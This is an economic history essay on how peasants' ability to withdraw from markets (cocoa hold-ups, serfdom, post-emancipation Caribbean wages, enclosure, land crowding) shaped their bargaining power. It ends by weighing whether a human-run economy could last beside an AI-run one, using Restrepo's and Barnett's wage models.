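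The hold-up almost stopped both the export trade and trade within the colony. Little cocoa reached the market during the usual main selling season. The previous year's crop had been about 300,000 tons, which gives an idea of how much the farmers and their allies must have been holding back.

#### Who was withholding

Many of the people who took part were not peasants in the sense of small farmers relying on family labour. The commission thought this old description now fitted only a small minority of cocoa farms. Most farmers hired labourers, many of whom walked down from the north each season. Some owners lived elsewhere, and one man had 79 farms. Officials estimated that 30 percent of farmers had pledged at least one farm to a creditor.

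African brokers also had much to lose. They bought cocoa from farmers with money advanced by the European firms, and competition among the firms kept the brokers' commissions up. *Capitalists and Chiefs*, the historian Gareth Austin's study of a cocoa district in the inland kingdom of Asante, finds that employers, brokers and money-lenders were often the same people. Austin considers them a capitalist class, and the chiefs drew wealth from the same sources.

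The chiefs did much of the organising. A chief could send criers through his territory to beat a gong and announce, under his oath, that nobody was to sell cocoa. By custom, anyone who broke such an order might have to answer for it in the chief's court. These orders had no force under colonial law, which made it an offence to punish people for ignoring them. Some witnesses told the commission that the chiefs had imposed the hold-up against the wishes of most farmers. They may have had their own interests, but the use of oaths suggests how the farmers stopped one another from selling early. It also means some households probably withheld their cocoa because they feared their chief.

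#### How far food mattered

Cocoa farmers still grew most of their own food, including cassava, plantains, yams and maize. The commission found it hard to generalize about how self-supporting they were, but was impressed that they had held out for six months "without visible strain". It concluded that the basis of their independence was still largely intact.

They had other advantages. The colony had no direct tax, so no collector was demanding cash, an important difference from Tanganyika. Dried cocoa also keeps for a while, so a farmer who refused to sell in December could hope to sell the same beans in May. He was postponing most of his income rather than giving it up. Some of the hardship would have fallen on hired labourers, whose pay sometimes depended on the price of cocoa or came in cocoa.

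This is close to the first row of the table, in which the farmer stays at home and eats during the dispute. But food cannot explain why this hold-up succeeded when others did not. Farmers had also refused to sell in 1924 and 1930–31 but failed both times, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Cocoa farmers in the Gold Coast successfully defend their livelihoods, 1937*. They presumably had at least as much home-grown food then. In Nigeria, where most of the same firms had signed a similar agreement, farmers sold their 1937 crop as usual.

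#### What the other side stood to lose

The Gold Coast produced 42 percent of the world's cocoa exports, and manufacturers could not have replaced that for long. But the buyers could wait for some months because stocks were building up. World consumption had dropped from about 709,000 tons in 1936 to 627,000 in 1937, mostly because of an American slump, while exports had just reached a record of nearly 720,000 tons.

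The merchant firms were in a weaker position than the chocolate manufacturers. They handled about three-quarters of the crop and also sold imported goods to the farmers, so the hold-up hurt their crop trade and the boycott hurt their sales. Cloth and other merchandise piled up in their stores and in the customs sheds.

The colonial government needed the trade too. In 1936 it collected £363,000 from the tax on cocoa exports and £2,140,000 from import duties, most of which people ultimately paid out of cocoa money. Hansard's *West Africa Cocoa Trade Commission* records one member of the British parliament asking what the government would do about the boycott, and another asking about Lancashire's exports of cotton cloth. Ormsby-Gore admitted that the boycott had seriously affected demand for European goods, particularly cotton.

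#### What the farmers won

The Nowell commission helped arrange a truce soon after it arrived, and the firms suspended their agreement until October 1938. In Hansard (1939) the next Colonial Secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, confirms that the suspension ended the hold-up. This is good evidence of leverage, because the firms changed their conduct to get the cocoa moving. They suspended the Nigerian agreement at the same time, so Nigerian farmers benefited without having given up any sales.

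The terms of the truce may have been less favourable than this suggests. In Hansard's *Gold Coast Cocoa Industry*, one member of parliament complains that a quota agreement was made with the firms in the buying pool without consulting the independent firms that had refused to join the pool. If the quotas fixed each firm's share of the trade, they would have preserved much of the arrangement the farmers had objected to. The hold-up also could do little to change the world price, which depended on how much chocolate Americans were buying.

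The commission proposed that Gold Coast farmers sell through their own association, and a local committee was still studying the plan in February 1939. Meredith's *The Colonial Office, British Business Interests and the Reform of Cocoa Marketing* shows that during the war the Colonial Office imposed a marketing system that the merchant firms had designed, and later decided to make it permanent. The farmers had stopped one arrangement but had little control over what replaced it. State marketing boards of the kind that later taxed Nigerian growers heavily came out of the same wartime system.

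### Tanzania's reforms in the 1980s

Tanzania's government also reversed policies that farmers disliked, but it is much harder to tell whether farmers caused the change. From about 1984 it raised the official prices of maize and export crops, devalued the currency, relaxed some import controls and let private traders compete with state buyers. In 1986 it agreed a reform programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

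The argument that peasants had bargaining power starts with their move away from cash crops in the preceding years. When farmers sold less cotton to the state, the government earned less foreign currency and could import fewer of the goods that might have persuaded them to grow more. This gave the government an obvious reason to offer farmers better terms.

But deliveries had been disappointing for years before the government changed course. It could wait partly because foreign donors, above all the Nordic countries and the World Bank, were giving it some of the largest sums of aid in the world, and this aid arrived whether or not peasants delivered their crops. Clark and colleagues argue that aid makes a government less dependent on its citizens and more dependent on its donors. The donors can then insist on reforms, provided they are willing to stop paying.

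By the mid-1980s the donors had lost patience. The Heritage Foundation's *Tanzania* presents devaluation, easier imports and higher crop prices as a response to pressure from the IMF and the World Bank. The foundation, a conservative American think tank, was hostile to Tanzanian socialism and the aid that had paid for it, so it had little interest in other explanations. Still, *Structural Adjustment, Economic Performance, and Aid Dependency in Tanzania* (Agrawal, Ahmed and colleagues, 1993) notes that aid rose sharply when the reform programme began, as one would expect if the government was exchanging policies for money.

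Some changes came before the 1986 agreement. The ruling party decided in October 1982 to give farming higher priority, and agriculture's share of public investment rose from 13 percent in 1982/83 to 28 percent in 1984/85. Falling deliveries may have begun to worry the leadership. But the government was already in a long argument with the IMF by then, and it may have hoped that early reforms would help settle it.

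Both pressures probably mattered, in sequence. Peasants who stopped growing export crops helped to empty the treasury, as did expensive oil and the war with Uganda in 1978–79. The shortage of foreign currency then made the government dependent on donors, who set the conditions. If this is right, the peasants' withdrawal contributed to the reforms without giving them any say over the terms. Farmers got higher official prices and more goods in the shops, but the reforms also cut public services, and poor families who bought their maize meal lost a subsidy on it.

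The new freedom to sell did not always put farmers in a strong position. The Heritage Foundation describes farmers who sold maize to private traders for little more than half the official price because the coming seasonal rains would have ruined the crop. They could not refuse bad offers for six months, as cocoa growers with dry beans in a shed had been able to do.

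## How exit options are closed or lost

The Tanzanian farmers who had to sell maize before the rains were in a weak position for a few weeks. Governments and employers can weaken peasants for generations by taking their land or forbidding them to leave. Peasants can also lose an exit option through their own planting decisions, without anyone intending it.

### Free land and serfdom

A ruler who is short of people can try to keep them with good terms or with force. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) explains why landowners so often wanted force. Domar took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of how Russian peasants became serfs. He later found that Nieboer and others had stated it earlier, and he published his own version in 1970.

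Suppose anyone may clear good land, and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on it. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to leave it about 100 sacks, or it will farm for itself, so he has almost nothing left to live on. If the government gives all the land to landowners, peasants can no longer clear their own, but they can still move between estates. The landowners are short of workers, so they bid against one another until the peasants again keep nearly everything they grow. The bidding stops only when the government forbids peasants to move. A landowner can then take 50 sacks if the family can survive on the other 50.

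Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but no large class living on rent. Russia in the late seventeenth century had plenty of land and many landowners, but its peasants were serfs. In a crowded country, peasants can be free and landowners can still collect rent, because a tenant who leaves will find nothing better.

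Domar acknowledged that some land is better than the rest and that a new farm needs animals and tools, so a few landowners could earn rent from free tenants even where land was plentiful. A government could also support people who did not farm by taxing those who did. Neither rents nor taxes were enough for the rulers of Moscow, who were at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years after 1492 and also fought the Crimean Tatars. They paid their soldiers by granting them estates.

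Russian peasants were free before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later. Russia's conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened large areas of better soil to people who wanted to escape high taxes, Tatar raids and Ivan the Terrible. Peasants were leaving estates that were worth little without them.

Some powerful Russians had opposed limits on peasants' movement. Great landowners could attract peasants by offering protection and privileges, so free movement suited them, as it suited lords in Burma and Java who were gaining followers. The soldiers with small estates could not compete and wanted the government to stop peasants from moving. Ivan and the civil wars after his dynasty ended weakened the great landowners, and the peasants lost their most useful allies. Villages also had a reason to hold peasants back. The government taxed each village as a whole, so when a family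 left, its neighbours had to pay its share until the next census.

Domar knew that his theory could not predict serfdom by itself, because it did not explain what governments would do. Where land is free but the government is unwilling to bind peasants to it, farmers remain free. A government can also impose serfdom after free land has run out, as Russia did in Ukraine in the eighteenth century. England was harder for Domar to explain, because the Black Death killed so many people after 1348 that land became plentiful, yet serfdom did not come back. He suggested that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants would want other landowners' peasants to be free to move.

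Domar also worked out when an owner would profit from freeing his workers. Suppose a free worker produces 120 sacks and earns a wage of 70, while a slave produces 100 and eats 30. Freeing the slave would raise output by 20 sacks but labor costs by 40, so the owner won't do it. If population growth pushes the free wage down to 35 sacks and output per worker stays the same, freeing the slave raises labor costs by only 5. The owner now does better with free workers, and Domar remarked that the slaves become free "provided they stay poor". Peasants in this position gain the legal right to leave at about the time the empty land runs out.

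### When scarcity makes workers freer

Many historians drew the opposite conclusion to Domar's from the evidence in western Europe. They argued that the Black Death weakened serfdom by leaving farms vacant, which gave peasants somewhere else to go (VoxEU, *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*). In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which scarce labour can either strengthen or weaken coercion.

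In the model, an employer can make a worker's exit option worse by spending money on force, which the two economists call "guns". This covers guards, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing or running away more painful. If a worker could earn the equivalent of 50 sacks elsewhere, but the employer's guards make escape worth 20 sacks less to him, the employer needs to offer terms worth only 30.

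An employer cannot get effort just by ordering it, so he pays a reward when the harvest is good. A worker who tries harder has more good harvests and collects the reward more often. Force lets the employer offer a smaller reward, which saves him more when he has to pay it often. Employers who want a lot of effort therefore gain the most from force.

When a worker's exit option improves, the employer has to offer a larger reward for success. He therefore settles for less effort, pays the reward less often and saves less by using force. Suppose the worker's alternative improves from 50 sacks to 60, and the employer responds by cutting his guards until escape costs 15 sacks instead of 20. The worker's terms rise from 30 sacks to 45, with 10 sacks of the gain coming from the better alternative and 5 from the reduced use of force.

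Labour scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. It lowers total output, which raises crop prices and gives each employer more reason to force people to work. But other employers and the towns also want workers, which improves the workers' alternatives and discourages force. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. In a hypothetical case, a good harvest is worth 100 shillings to an employer and the worker could earn 40 elsewhere. If a plague raises the harvest's value to 140 and the worker's outside earnings to 50, the gap grows from 60 to 90 and the employer will use more force. If it raises them to 110 and 80, the gap shrinks to 30 and he will use less.

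Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why serfdom declined in western Europe and grew in the east. Western demand kept the price of eastern grain high when population fell, and eastern towns were few and weak, so runaways had few places to go. This explanation is plausible, but the model was not a test of it. In *Contagious Coercion*, Raster (2023) used plague outbreaks in the Baltics to study when scarce labour leads to more coercion, and also found suggestive evidence on why it did not in western Europe.

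The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about escape. In Domar's, the government can prevent it completely, so abundant land outside the estate does not help a serf. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, a worker can always run away, though at some loss to himself, and employers have to consider where he might go. Real serfs were somewhere in between, since Domar himself notes that they often ran away.

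In the later model, employers mostly pay for force themselves. In practice, they have usually done better by getting the state to supply it. A landowner who can call on the police needs fewer guards, and a law against leaving makes it harder for his workers to quit and for other landowners to hire them away. In the model, workers who escape may also end up with another coercive employer, so each employer's coercion makes it easier for the others to coerce.

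### The sugar colonies after 1838

Slavery ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies on 1 August 1838, and in many colonies more than half of the freed people had left the plantations by early autumn. Some came back by spring because they could not find other work, but wages rose sharply and stayed high until 1845. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their pre-emancipation level. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, set out to explain this fall and what happened over the next 65 years.

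#### How planters kept their workers

Most freed people wanted the cottages and gardens they had used as slaves, or land of their own. The planters, who dominated the legislatures and courts, used the cottages to control their workers. A worker who left mid-season, or refused the very long hours of the sugar harvest, could lose his house and his garden crops. The sugar and food harvests came at the same time, so a worker who kept his cottage had to neglect the food crop that might have made him less dependent on it.

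Governments also made it hard to get other land. The Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad and at first kept it off the market. Elsewhere it often sold only large lots or asked artificially high prices, and laws prevented poor buyers from pooling their money to buy an estate and divide it. People who settled on unused land without permission risked prison. Some magistrates were former plantation overseers who treated trespass as theft, so a man could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned estate.

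Trinidad, Guyana and Jamaica also paid to bring in workers from India on fixed contracts. In the bargaining formula of the previous section, a smaller garden lowers the worker's fallback, and the arrival of new workers raises the planter's. Both changes allow the planter to pay less.

The planters' power depended partly on geography. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options* compares Barbados with its neighbour St Vincent. Barbados is low and fairly flat, and more than 95 percent of it belonged to plantations. St Vincent grew sugar around the coast, while about 70 percent of the island, mostly in the hills, was still public land. The public land made no difference to slaves, because the hills were not remote enough to hide in. After emancipation, people in St Vincent could settle there and grow food and export crops. Barbados had no comparable land, and British colonial law prevented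 people there from moving to other islands.

#### What happened when sugar declined

The price of sugar fell by about three-quarters between 1838 and 1913. Across the colonies as a whole, wages were uncorrelated with the price, even though sugar was the main employer. Dippel and colleagues argued that cheaper sugar lowered wages by reducing the demand for workers, but also raised them by ruining planters, who then had less money and political power to keep people from farming for themselves.

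The second effect was strongest in the Virgin Islands. Hurricanes destroyed the plantations, and sugar was too cheap to justify rebuilding them. Many planters abandoned their land, and former slaves raised livestock on small plots. In Barbados, planters kept growing sugar on almost the whole island. Within about twenty years, wages in the Virgin Islands had nearly tripled relative to those in Barbados, even though the main employers had gone out of business.

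For the wider comparison, the economists collected wages, exports and prison admissions for fourteen colonies from the yearly reports that officials sent to London. They measured the planters' strength by sugar's share of exports, and coercion by new prisoners per head of population. They asked whether wages rose in a colony as sugar's share of its exports fell, allowing for lasting differences between colonies and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

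Their estimates for the whole period are as follows. The two effects on wages multiply rather than add.

| What happened to sugar's share of exports | Effect of cheaper sugar on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Combined effect on wages | Change in imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | −21% | None | −21% | None |
| Fell by about half | −21% | +27% | About zero | −29% |
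| Fell to nothing | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

Rising wages might have led planters to abandon sugar, rather than sugar's decline raising wages. To check this, the economists used only the part of the decline that they could predict from hurricanes and how much of a colony's land suited sugar cane. The results were about the same.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The same economists report in VoxEU that halving the planters' power raised wages by 60 percent, considerably more than in the table. UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets* gives the example of Grenada, where wages rose 38 percent more than in Barbados over the period.

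The economists attribute about three-quarters of the effect on wages to reduced coercion. This share is harder to accept than the overall result, because a planter who gave up stopped lobbying for harsh laws but also left land empty, and people could earn more by farming it whatever the law was. Hilly islands that were bad for sugar also had more land to settle. Evidence from hurricanes and geography can therefore show that the decline of plantations raised wages, but it cannot cleanly separate the effect of weaker coercion from that of more land. The prison figures are also imperfect because they count people jailed for ordinary crimes as well as squatters.

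Jamaica had 2,114 small freehold farms in 1838, 50,000 in 1860 and 111,957 in 1890, and the peasants' share of exports rose from about 10 percent in 1850 to 39 percent in 1890. Every abandoned estate gave people more places to settle and left fewer planters to pay for keeping them out. The new farmers also gained some political influence, because their votes helped merchants and lawyers who did business with them win seats in the legislature.

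### Keeping subsistence farming poor

In 1954 the St Lucian economist Arthur Lewis gave the general reason for policies that take away peasants' exit options. Employers have to pay workers at least what they could earn on their own land, so he concluded, in a passage quoted by VoxEU, that capitalists have "a direct interest in holding down the productivity of the subsistence workers". He added that plantation owners with influence in government often forced peasants off their land.

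By Lewis's logic, an employer can benefit when peasants earn little from their own land, even if he evicts no one. Suppose a hill family can grow 60 sacks a year, so the nearest estate has to offer it 60. If better seed and a road would let the family earn 80, the estate would have to offer 80. Its owner therefore has a reason to vote against spending public money on the road, even if he wishes the family well. If the soil becomes poorer and the plot yields only 40 sacks, he can cut the wage by a third.

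Taxes can also close exit options. Small farms in the Caribbean often paid more in total tax than large estates did, and export duties were sometimes higher on peasants' crops than on sugar. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2016) include such land taxes in an index of coercion, along with low tariffs on imported foods that competed with what smallholders grew. Cheap food imports hurt smallholders who sell crops such as yams to pay their taxes, though they help families that buy their food.

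Families can also lose their land over unpaid cash taxes. In Jamaica the government took back 18,000 acres from smallholders after 1869 because they had not paid what they owed on it. In the Virgin Islands, peasants who had escaped the plantations lived mainly by raising animals, which officials could count and tax. When officials doubled the livestock tax in 1853, they provoked a riot.

A cash tax pushes people into wage work when they have too little land to grow crops for sale. A family with good land and a buyer for its crops can often pay the tax without working for anyone else. In 1894 the Cape Colony introduced a tax of ten shillings a year on African men in the Glen Grey district who had no titled land, unless they had worked outside the district for three months. The tax was hard to collect, and the Cape later repealed it. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 went much further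 by barring most Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered only about 7 percent of the country. As the reserves became more crowded, more families had to send men to the mines and white-owned farms to earn money for taxes and food.

### Enclosure and the reach of the state

Enclosure replaces shared rights in land with private ownership. In eighteenth-century England, a cottager with no field of his own might still keep a cow on the village common and gather firewood there. When Parliament approved the enclosure of the common, farm owners received fenced land in place of their old rights. The cottager might get a plot too small for a cow, or nothing if he had used the common only by custom. He could stay in the village, but he now needed wages to buy milk and fuel.

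Landowners sometimes enclosed land because they no longer wanted workers. Domar notes that sheep need a lot of land and little labour, and that in the sixteenth century English landowners expanded their flocks at the expense of crops and people. A peasant on such an estate lost his land, and he would have gained nothing by threatening to leave, because the owner no longer depended on his labour and wanted him gone. Owners therefore didn't need a law to stop peasants from leaving.

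Scott's history of the Southeast Asian hills ends around 1945, after which governments became much better at reaching people who had moved away to avoid them. In Malaya, communist rebels fighting the British got food and recruits from farmers along the edge of the jungle. Many of these farmers were Chinese families who had settled there without title during the Depression and the Japanese occupation. From 1950 the government moved about half a million people into fenced villages, where police guarded the gates and controlled the supply of rice. The army moved these families mainly because they grew their own food at the edge of the jungle, as they had done to survive the war.

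Tanzania's government used similar methods for a different purpose when it forced people into villages in the 1970s. In both countries, once the government could send lorries and soldiers to scattered homesteads, it no longer had to wait for people to come within its reach. Roads also bring traders, teachers and nurses, so many remote farmers ask for them even though tax collectors and soldiers will use them too.

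### Cacao in the Sulawesi hills

Peasants can lose their exit option even when no planter, tax collector or soldier is involved. In *Land's End* (2014), the anthropologist Tania Li describes such a loss among the Lauje highlanders of Central Sulawesi, Indonesia, whom she visited over two decades.

When Li first went there, the highlanders grew rice and maize on patches that they cleared, planted briefly and left to grow back into forest. Whoever first cleared a patch of old forest had a claim to it, and his descendants shared the right to use it. A family that needed a field could usually borrow one from relatives. Around 1990 highlanders began to plant cacao because they wanted money for better houses, clothes and schooling.

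By local custom, a tree belonged to whoever planted it. This had caused little trouble when people planted a few fruit trees, but cacao stays in the ground for many years and shades out food crops. A family that filled a shared patch with cacao had in practice made it private property, and people soon began to buy and sell such plots.

A hypothetical village shows how quickly shared land can disappear. Ten families share 100 hectares. Each clears one hectare a year for food, then lets it rest for nine years. Four of the families then plant two hectares of cacao each year for five years, which permanently takes 40 hectares out of the rotation. If all ten still clear a hectare a year for food, they have only 60 hectares to rotate through, so the land can rest for only five years and harvests begin to shrink. If all ten families plant cacao at this rate from the start, it covers all 100 hectares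 after five years.

A family that would rather keep growing maize still has good reason to plant trees, because a neighbour may plant any hectare it leaves in the shared pool and reduce its share. Each family's choice makes sense, but together these choices end the arrangement that let any family get a field when it needed one.

Some highlanders did well and bought more land. Others had too few trees, or sold plots to pay for food, debts and medical care, and ended up with little or no land. In their parents' time, people in this position could clear new forest, but by now hardly any was left within reach. The families who prospered needed few workers because cacao takes much less labour than field crops, so people without land could not find enough paid work locally. Few of them had the schooling or contacts to get a decent job elsewhere.

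These families had lost their two most important sources of bargaining power, because they could no longer feed themselves during a dispute and nobody depended on their work. The new owners of the land were often their cousins, and Li found no company or government department that had driven the families off it. Smallholders in Borneo had long avoided this outcome by growing rubber while keeping their rice land.

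Li's account comes from one group of highlanders in Sulawesi, and cacao does not have the same effect everywhere. Where forest is still plentiful, or farms need many hired workers, people who lose land can clear more or find work. The case shows that secure private property is not always enough to protect an exit option, because a family can sell its land in one bad year and its children cannot get it back when conditions improve.

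### Land in rural Africa today

Hyden's description of peasants who were short of labour rather than land fits Tanzania less well than it did when he began his research. The national census counted 12.3 million people in 1967 and 61.7 million in 2022. Many people moved to towns, but the rural population still grew from between 11 and 12 million to about 40 million. Total land area per rural resident fell from almost eight hectares to a little over two.

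The figure of two hectares a person, which would still give a family of six a generous farm, includes national parks, forests and land too dry to plant. It also averages crowded highlands with districts where people can still find new fields. Land is scarcer in Uganda, where the census counted 9.5 million people in 1969 and 45.9 million in 2024, so land per person fell from about two hectares to less than half a hectare.

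Crowding reduces a family's ability to live without trade, even if nobody takes its land. A couple with six hectares who need one for maize can leave the other five fallow or plant cotton on them. If they divide the land equally among four children, each child gets one and a half hectares. The child can still grow the maize, but has only half a hectare left over, and continuous planting will wear out the soil. The grandchildren may not have enough land to feed themselves.

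On Domar's theory, crowding should reduce landowners' temptation to tie peasants down, because workers and tenants can be hired cheaply without force. Rural Africans today may therefore face less forced labour than their great-grandparents did, but be less able to refuse a low wage. They may also have better alternatives in towns, which did not exist on the same scale a century ago. Those alternatives help only people who can get the jobs, and workers who rely on them become dependent on urban employers instead.

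### What can be recovered

Governments can repeal a law against leaving much more easily than they can restore the land that made leaving worthwhile. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, but most of them had to pay for the land they received in instalments meant to last 49 years. These payments continued until their cancellation took effect in 1907. Governments can also easily reverse taxes that favour large estates, but a family that has already forfeited its farm for unpaid tax gains little from a lower rate.

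Peasants can regain land when its owners no longer want it. The clearest example here is the growth of freeholds in Jamaica, which took decades and the collapse of the island's main industry. If the land is still profitable, a government has to buy it or take it from owners who will resist. This would be especially awkward in the Sulawesi hills, where many owners are small farmers themselves. If they replaced their cacao with maize, their landless neighbours would still have no right to a share of the harvest.

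People can relearn farming skills while somebody nearby still practises them, and local smiths could make hoes again if there was enough demand. Refuge from the state is harder to recover, because even if a weak government lets its roads wash away and stops visiting distant villages for years, a stronger successor can repair the roads and return with better maps.

Exit options lost to crowding are the hardest to recover. In a crowded district, even an equal division of the land would not give every family enough to let its fields rest. Families can grow more on small plots with fertiliser and improved seed, and many would eat better if they did. But they would have to buy fertiliser and hybrid maize seed every year, because seed saved from hybrids yields less. A family that feeds itself this way needs money before each planting season, which it usually gets by selling part of its crop or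 working for someone else.

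## Whether a human-run economy could last beside an AI-run one

A family with little land that has to buy fertiliser every year cannot live without trade for long, even if its neighbours farm the same way. People who wanted to live without artificial intelligence could have the same problem beside an economy that no longer needed their work. Some economists think such people would always have a decent fallback, because they could keep producing things as people did before AI. Others expect the owners of AI systems to outbid them for land.

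Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do all the work that people do, including physical work through machines. Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on. In an AI-run economy, AI systems do nearly all the work and make most business decisions. In a human-run sector, people do the work and make the decisions without relying on AI. No AI-run economy exists yet, so the arguments about wages rely on economic models. The best evidence on living apart from such an economy comes from religious communities that refuse much modern technology.

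### When output becomes a sum

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modeled wages in an economy where AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and compute grows without limit. He distinguished bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, but it can grow without more supplementary work. Restrepo concluded that AI systems will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

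Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive, so output depends on having enough of both. Once AI systems can do all the bottleneck work, their output and people's output simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is what one unit of compute produces.

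Suppose it takes 5 units of compute to replace a worker, and each unit produces the equivalent of 4 sacks of grain. A worker then earns 20 sacks, because that is what an employer saves by hiring him instead of using compute. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, output is 6,000 sacks, and the workers earn a third of it. If compute grows to 100,000 units, output rises to 402,000 sacks, but the workers still earn 2,000 sacks in total, about half of 1 percent of it.

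People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate their jobs. Their wages can be comfortable but do not keep up with economic growth.

These results describe a distant limit. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. By those estimates, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, although AI systems may need less compute than a brain does for the same work.

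### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also argued that workers as a group cannot earn less after AGI than they did before it, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and live as they had before.

Suppose that before AGI 1,000 workers produced 20,000 sacks a year, or 20 each, and that afterwards the average wage falls to 15 sacks. Ten workers with the same mix of skills as the workforce then leave and return to the old methods. If 1 percent of the workers can produce 1 percent of the old output, they produce 200 sacks. The AI-run economy loses what these ten were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages, or 150 sacks, so total output rises by 50 sacks.

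Restrepo, however, assumes that competitive markets already maximize output. No one could then find another 50 sacks, so the average wage could not be 15 and must be at least 20.

Workers earning 15 sacks would leave for the zone, or an employer would offer them 16 to work in the old way, and wages would rise until nobody gained by moving. The zone would have this effect even if nobody lived there. It gives workers a floor, like the distant district to which a hungry farmer could move.

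### Who could actually go back

Restrepo's result concerns total wages, so some workers can still lose a great deal. Suppose that before AGI a driver earned 25 sacks and a cook 15. After AGI, AI systems drive very cheaply but people still like a human cook, so the driver earns 8 sacks and the cook 40. Their combined income rises from 40 sacks to 48, which is consistent with the result, but the driver loses about two-thirds of his income.

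The driver cannot escape to a no-AGI zone by himself, because the old economy also needed cooks. A cook who joined him would give up 40 sacks for 15. The people who most want to go back are those whose skills have lost their value, and they cannot rebuild the old economy without the people who have gained from the new one.

How quickly such losses come depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and workers to have time to move to other tasks. If the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when someone works out how. The drop is worst for workers when AI takes over the last task that suited their skills.

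The argument also holds only if a small group can produce as much per person as a large one, a condition economists call constant returns to scale. This is reasonable for growing maize but less so for making ploughs. Suppose a plough works takes 1,000 sacks a year to run, however many ploughs it makes. That is a tenth of a sack each for 10,000 households, but 10 sacks each for 100 households, which is half the income of a household that earns 20. A small zone would therefore be poorer than the economy it was meant to copy, and the floor under wages would be lower.

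In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers "much less assured" than he does. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but people today already work in a partly automated one. Wages after AGI could therefore be higher than in an economy without computers but lower than they are now. People who wanted to recreate the economy of 2026 would also need its computers, and a few thousand households could not make the chips.

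### Competing for land

Restrepo's argument has a more serious problem when production needs a scarce input besides people and compute, such as land. He acknowledges that a no-AGI zone would then have to compete with the AI-run economy for that input.

Suppose a household in such a zone rents five acres, grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 30 of them to live. At first land rents for 4 sacks an acre, but then firms want it for data centres, power plants and automated factories.

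| Rent per acre (sacks) | Landowner receives | Household keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 18 | 90 | 10 |

The household works as hard and harvests as much as before, but it can no longer feed itself. If it owned the five acres, it would still have all 100 sacks.

Restrepo's answer is that people own land as well as their labour. In the table, the landowner and the household together receive 100 sacks in both cases, and in his model the total of wages and income from scarce resources cannot fall. He also expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy. He is right about the total, but a tenant does not receive his landlord's rent, and even people who start with land can lose it, as Li's highlanders did. The result therefore protects a human-run sector only if its members own enough land and keep it.

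Matthew Barnett made the pessimistic case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. If labour and capital double but land stays fixed, output less than doubles, because each worker has less land to work with.

In a standard formula, output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

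where A now stands for the level of technology, L for labour, K for capital and W for land, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is a × Y / L. If land's exponent c is 0.1 and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages fall by about half. Technology would have to become twice as productive just to keep them where they were.

Barnett accepts that technology may improve faster than this for many years. He thinks progress must eventually slow, because even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. When all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. AI systems do not eat, so hunger would not limit their numbers, which could keep growing as long as they earned enough to pay for their electricity and hardware.

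He guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula cannot supply these probabilities. The outcome depends largely on how important land turns out to be and how fast technology improves, and nobody has good numbers for either in an economy of this kind.

Critics reply that AI is better understood as capital. Machines have replaced particular kinds of work for two centuries, yet wages have risen because people with better tools produced more and new industries needed workers. On this view, AI will take over tasks unevenly, and many people will move up to managing AI systems. If managers become unnecessary too, people can live as owners, setting goals for an economy in which they no longer have to work.

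The first part of this reply is a disagreement about whether AI will become a full substitute for people. If it does, as Barnett assumes by definition, the history of looms and railways is a weak guide. The second part is closer to his position than it sounds, because his claim was about wages, and he also thought that people might live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity. But neither part gives much reason to expect a human-run sector to last. Its members have chosen not to manage AI systems, and if they live on dividends from AI companies, they still depend on those companies.

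Economists sometimes answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett points out that the principle does not determine how large the weaker party's gain will be, and is compatible with wages too low to buy food. It does imply that voluntary trade cannot leave people worse off than they would be on their own, but that is of little help to people who can no longer afford the land they would need to support themselves.

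### What data centres use now

AI uses far too little land to threaten the food supply. Breakthrough Journal's *Why Land Use Is the Dumbest Argument in the Data Center Fight* estimates that data centres in the United States occupy 27,000 to 47,000 acres now and will occupy 64,000 to 215,000 by 2035. The highest figure equals about 0.02 percent of American farmland. Housing and other development took 11 million acres of agricultural land between 2001 and 2016.

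The journal favors one side of this debate, as its title suggests, and its estimate for today extrapolates from 79 operating sites. The estimate counts only the sites themselves, whereas Barnett's argument concerns all the land an AI-run economy might use, including for power stations, mines and factories. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred before food production was in danger.

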